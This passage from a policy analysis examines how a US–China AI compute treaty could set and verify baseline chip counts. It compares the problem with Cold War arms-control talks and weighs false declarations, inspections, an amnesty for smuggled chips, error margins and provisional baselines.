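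They reached a compromise in June 1991. According to the FAS history, the weapons stayed with the navy but counted towards the Soviet limits, under a legally binding statement separate from the treaty. The Soviet Union also promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks beyond the Urals and to leave enough evidence for satellites to confirm it.

Chips are much easier to move than tanks. If a treaty counted chips by location, a Chinese or American company could ship servers to a data centre in a country outside the treaty before the count and keep using them over the internet. A treaty would need to cover transfers during the negotiations as well as stocks on the baseline date.

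### Who gains from a false declaration?

Under a freeze, a country that overstates its stock gets room to grow. If China had 1.8 million H100e and declared 2.5 million, it could add 700,000 later without breaking the treaty. Overstating the five hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e by only 10% would give the United States room for another 1.4 million, more than Chinese companies had acquired in total through official channels by the end of 2025. Companies could inflate their counts without inventing chips, by including broken ones or ones still on their way to a data centre.

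Hiding chips has different effects. The table assumes that China has 1.1 million H100e from official channels and another 660,000 from smuggling, Epoch AI's median estimate.

| Cap | China declares all its chips | China hides the smuggled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at its own level | May hold 1.76 million and does | May hold 1.1 million but has 1.76 million |
| Common ceiling of 1.5 million | Must give up 260,000 | Can add 400,000, for a real total of 2.16 million |
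| Common ceiling of 14 million | Can grow to 14 million | Can grow to a real total of 14.66 million |

Under a freeze, China would have the same number of chips on the first day whether or not it declared the smuggled ones. Declaring them would even help its capacity, because it could repair them openly and replace them when they wore out. It would gain from hiding them only if it wanted compute that inspectors couldn't monitor, or if admitting to them would do it too much harm. Under a common ceiling, a country would gain directly from hiding chips, just as a side in the MBFR talks would have gained from understating its troop numbers.

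American export policy could give China another reason to understate its stock of AI chips. If the United States adopted one of the proposals to limit chip sales to China based on the ratio of the two countries' compute, China could buy more chips if it appeared to have fewer.

### How large could the undeclared stock be?

If China declared only the 1.1 million H100e from official channels, the undeclared stock would be:

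290,000 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 26% of the declared total

660,000 ÷ 1,100,000 = 60% of the declared total

1,600,000 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 145% of the declared total

The hyperscalers would lead China by 13 to 1 based on the declared figure. The real lead would be about 10 to 1 at the low end of the smuggling interval and 5 to 1 at the high end. The declared total is also slightly uncertain. According to Epoch AI, nearly 300,000 H100e of allegedly smuggled compute equals about a quarter of what China made or bought legally, which implies a declared total closer to 1.2 million. That would lower the middle figure from 60% to 55%.

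In the MBFR talks, the disputed troops amounted to about 19% of the number the East declared. Even the lowest estimate of smuggled chips is a larger share than that of China's declared stock. But the median estimate is less than 5% of what the five American companies own. Washington might therefore tolerate the uncertainty in a treaty meant to preserve a large American lead, but not in one that gave both countries equal limits.

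### Checking the declarations

Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by combining several kinds of evidence, including sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. No single method would find every kind of error. China and the United States would run their own checks in addition to the joint ones.

| Check | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
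|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' sales records | Wrong numbers and types of chips at the first sale | Resold chips; false records from a chipmaker that works with its government |
| Customs data | Smuggled servers that appear in import records | Chip numbers and types, if records give only the value; false labels; chips made in China |
| Cloud customer checks | Rented chips assigned to the wrong country | Customers who use shell companies; chips that nobody rents out |
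| Inspection of declared sites | Chips that don't exist; wrong chip types | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Inspection of suspicious sites, electricity monitoring | Large undeclared clusters | Small clusters, or chips in storage |

Sales records and inspections are much more useful together. Megaspeed's missing chips were discovered when someone compared its imports with the chips Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. With a register of serial numbers, inspectors could make the same comparison for every buyer and learn which chips were missing, though not where they were.

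Inspections would also settle some of the largest uncertainties about known sites. For example, an inspector could open a few racks at Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre to find out which chips it uses.

Undeclared sites are much harder. Smuggled chips totaling 660,000 H100e would fill 660 clusters of 1,000 H100e each. With Nvidia's newest chips, a cluster of that size needs less than 1 MW for its computing hardware, a load that could easily go unnoticed at a factory or office complex.

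Random inspections might prove that a country was hiding chips without showing how many. Suppose American intelligence listed 1,000 suspicious buildings in China, 100 of which really contained undeclared chips. If inspectors visited 20 at random, they would have a good chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

On average, the inspectors would find chips in 2 of the 20 buildings. But that result is consistent with anywhere from about 2% to 28% of all the buildings containing chips (a 90% interval). The estimate of the hidden stock would still be uncertain by more than a factor of ten unless the inspectors visited many more buildings or had better information about where to look.

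Chinese-made chips raise another difficulty because Washington would have little reason to trust Huawei's accounts without other evidence, whereas Nvidia has to answer to American regulators and shareholders. Records from the Taiwanese and Korean companies that supplied many of Huawei's processors and much of its memory could help verify its chip sales up to 2026, but they would become less useful as Huawei switched to Chinese parts.

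China would want to inspect American data centres too. Most American companies don't publish how many chips they have, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Both sides could therefore complain, as the Soviets did, that inspections are a pretext for spying.

### An amnesty for smuggled chips

Chinese companies would have good reasons not to declare smuggled chips. The chips' serial numbers could lead American investigators to the sellers, and Washington could put the buyers on its Entity List. Beijing itself may not know how many smuggled chips there are, because buyers often used middlemen.

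Under an amnesty, the United States would promise not to punish Chinese companies for chips they declared before a deadline. It could still prosecute the exporters using other evidence. The CFE compromise suggests how to do this without embarrassing either side. China could list the chips in a separate statement and count them towards its total without explaining how they reached the country.

If half of the 660,000 H100e came forward, China's declared total would rise to 1.43 million, and the undeclared part would fall from 60% of it to:

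330,000 ÷ 1,430,000 ≈ 23%

An amnesty for smuggled chips wouldn't reveal those that the Chinese government wanted to keep secret. It would also reward smuggling, and companies might rush to smuggle more if they heard about it in advance. Limiting the amnesty to chips made before a past date would prevent that rush, since manufacturers know when they made each chip.

A more serious objection is that an amnesty could make a temporary problem permanent. If chips last five years and smuggling stops, nearly all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 will have worn out by the end of 2030. But if China declared them under a freeze, it could replace them indefinitely. The United States could insist that China not replace the declared chips when they fail. That would protect the American lead, but it would give Chinese companies less reason to declare smuggled chips.

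Whether an amnesty is worthwhile therefore depends on what Washington fears most. If it worries most about secret training runs, it should accept a larger Chinese allowance in exchange for knowing where the smuggled chips are. If it cares mainly about its lead in total compute, it might do better to leave those chips out of the baseline and try to stop new ones from arriving.

### A margin of error

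Two honest inspectors would rarely get the same count, because some chips break or are in transit. A treaty could set a margin within which discrepancies would not count as violations. The United States dropped its objection to the CFE data once the estimated discrepancy shrank to 3% or 4%.

An equal percentage margin would favour the United States. A margin of 5% would cover 710,000 H100e of the hyperscalers' stock but only 55,000 of China's declared stock. The American margin would exceed the median estimate of all smuggled chips in China. An equal number would favour China, because a margin of 300,000 H100e would be 2% of the American stock and 27% of China's. Neither kind of margin could safely be large enough to cover the uncertainty about smuggling, because a country could deliberately hide chips up to the limit.

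A margin is also the wrong way to handle disagreements about definitions, which the two governments could remove by agreeing on a list of ratings for every type of chip. For example, if Huawei's 910C were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, China's 650,000 chips of that type would count as about 250,000 H100e instead of 499,000. That difference involves no concealment, but it is almost as large as the lowest estimate of smuggled chips.

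### A provisional baseline

The governments could also start with provisional figures and correct them later. This would stop the stocks from growing while they argued.

If the baseline started from each country's own claims and inspectors had to disprove them, both countries would exaggerate. It would be better to start with the chips that sales records or inspectors had already confirmed, and to raise a country's allowance only when it showed inspectors more. A country would then gain nothing by exaggerating. Under a freeze, China would also have a reason to reveal smuggled chips, as long as the amnesty protected their owners.

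The same procedure would fail under a common ceiling, because showing inspectors more chips wouldn't raise a country's allowance and might force it to give some chips up. The treaty would then have to rely on penalties, such as cutting a country's allowance by two chips for every undeclared chip inspectors found.

Provisional figures can last longer than anyone intends. The SALT I freeze was supposed to give the two governments time to negotiate a better agreement, but the United States never ratified its successor, SALT II. Brady lists President Carter's decision not to seek the Senate's approval among the setbacks that also hurt the MBFR talks. A country satisfied with its provisional allowance would have little reason to correct the figures quickly, so the treaty would need a deadline for corrections. The CFE treaty's 90 days were enough to compare lists of tanks, but American and Chinese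 inspectors would probably need much longer to find and count millions of chips.
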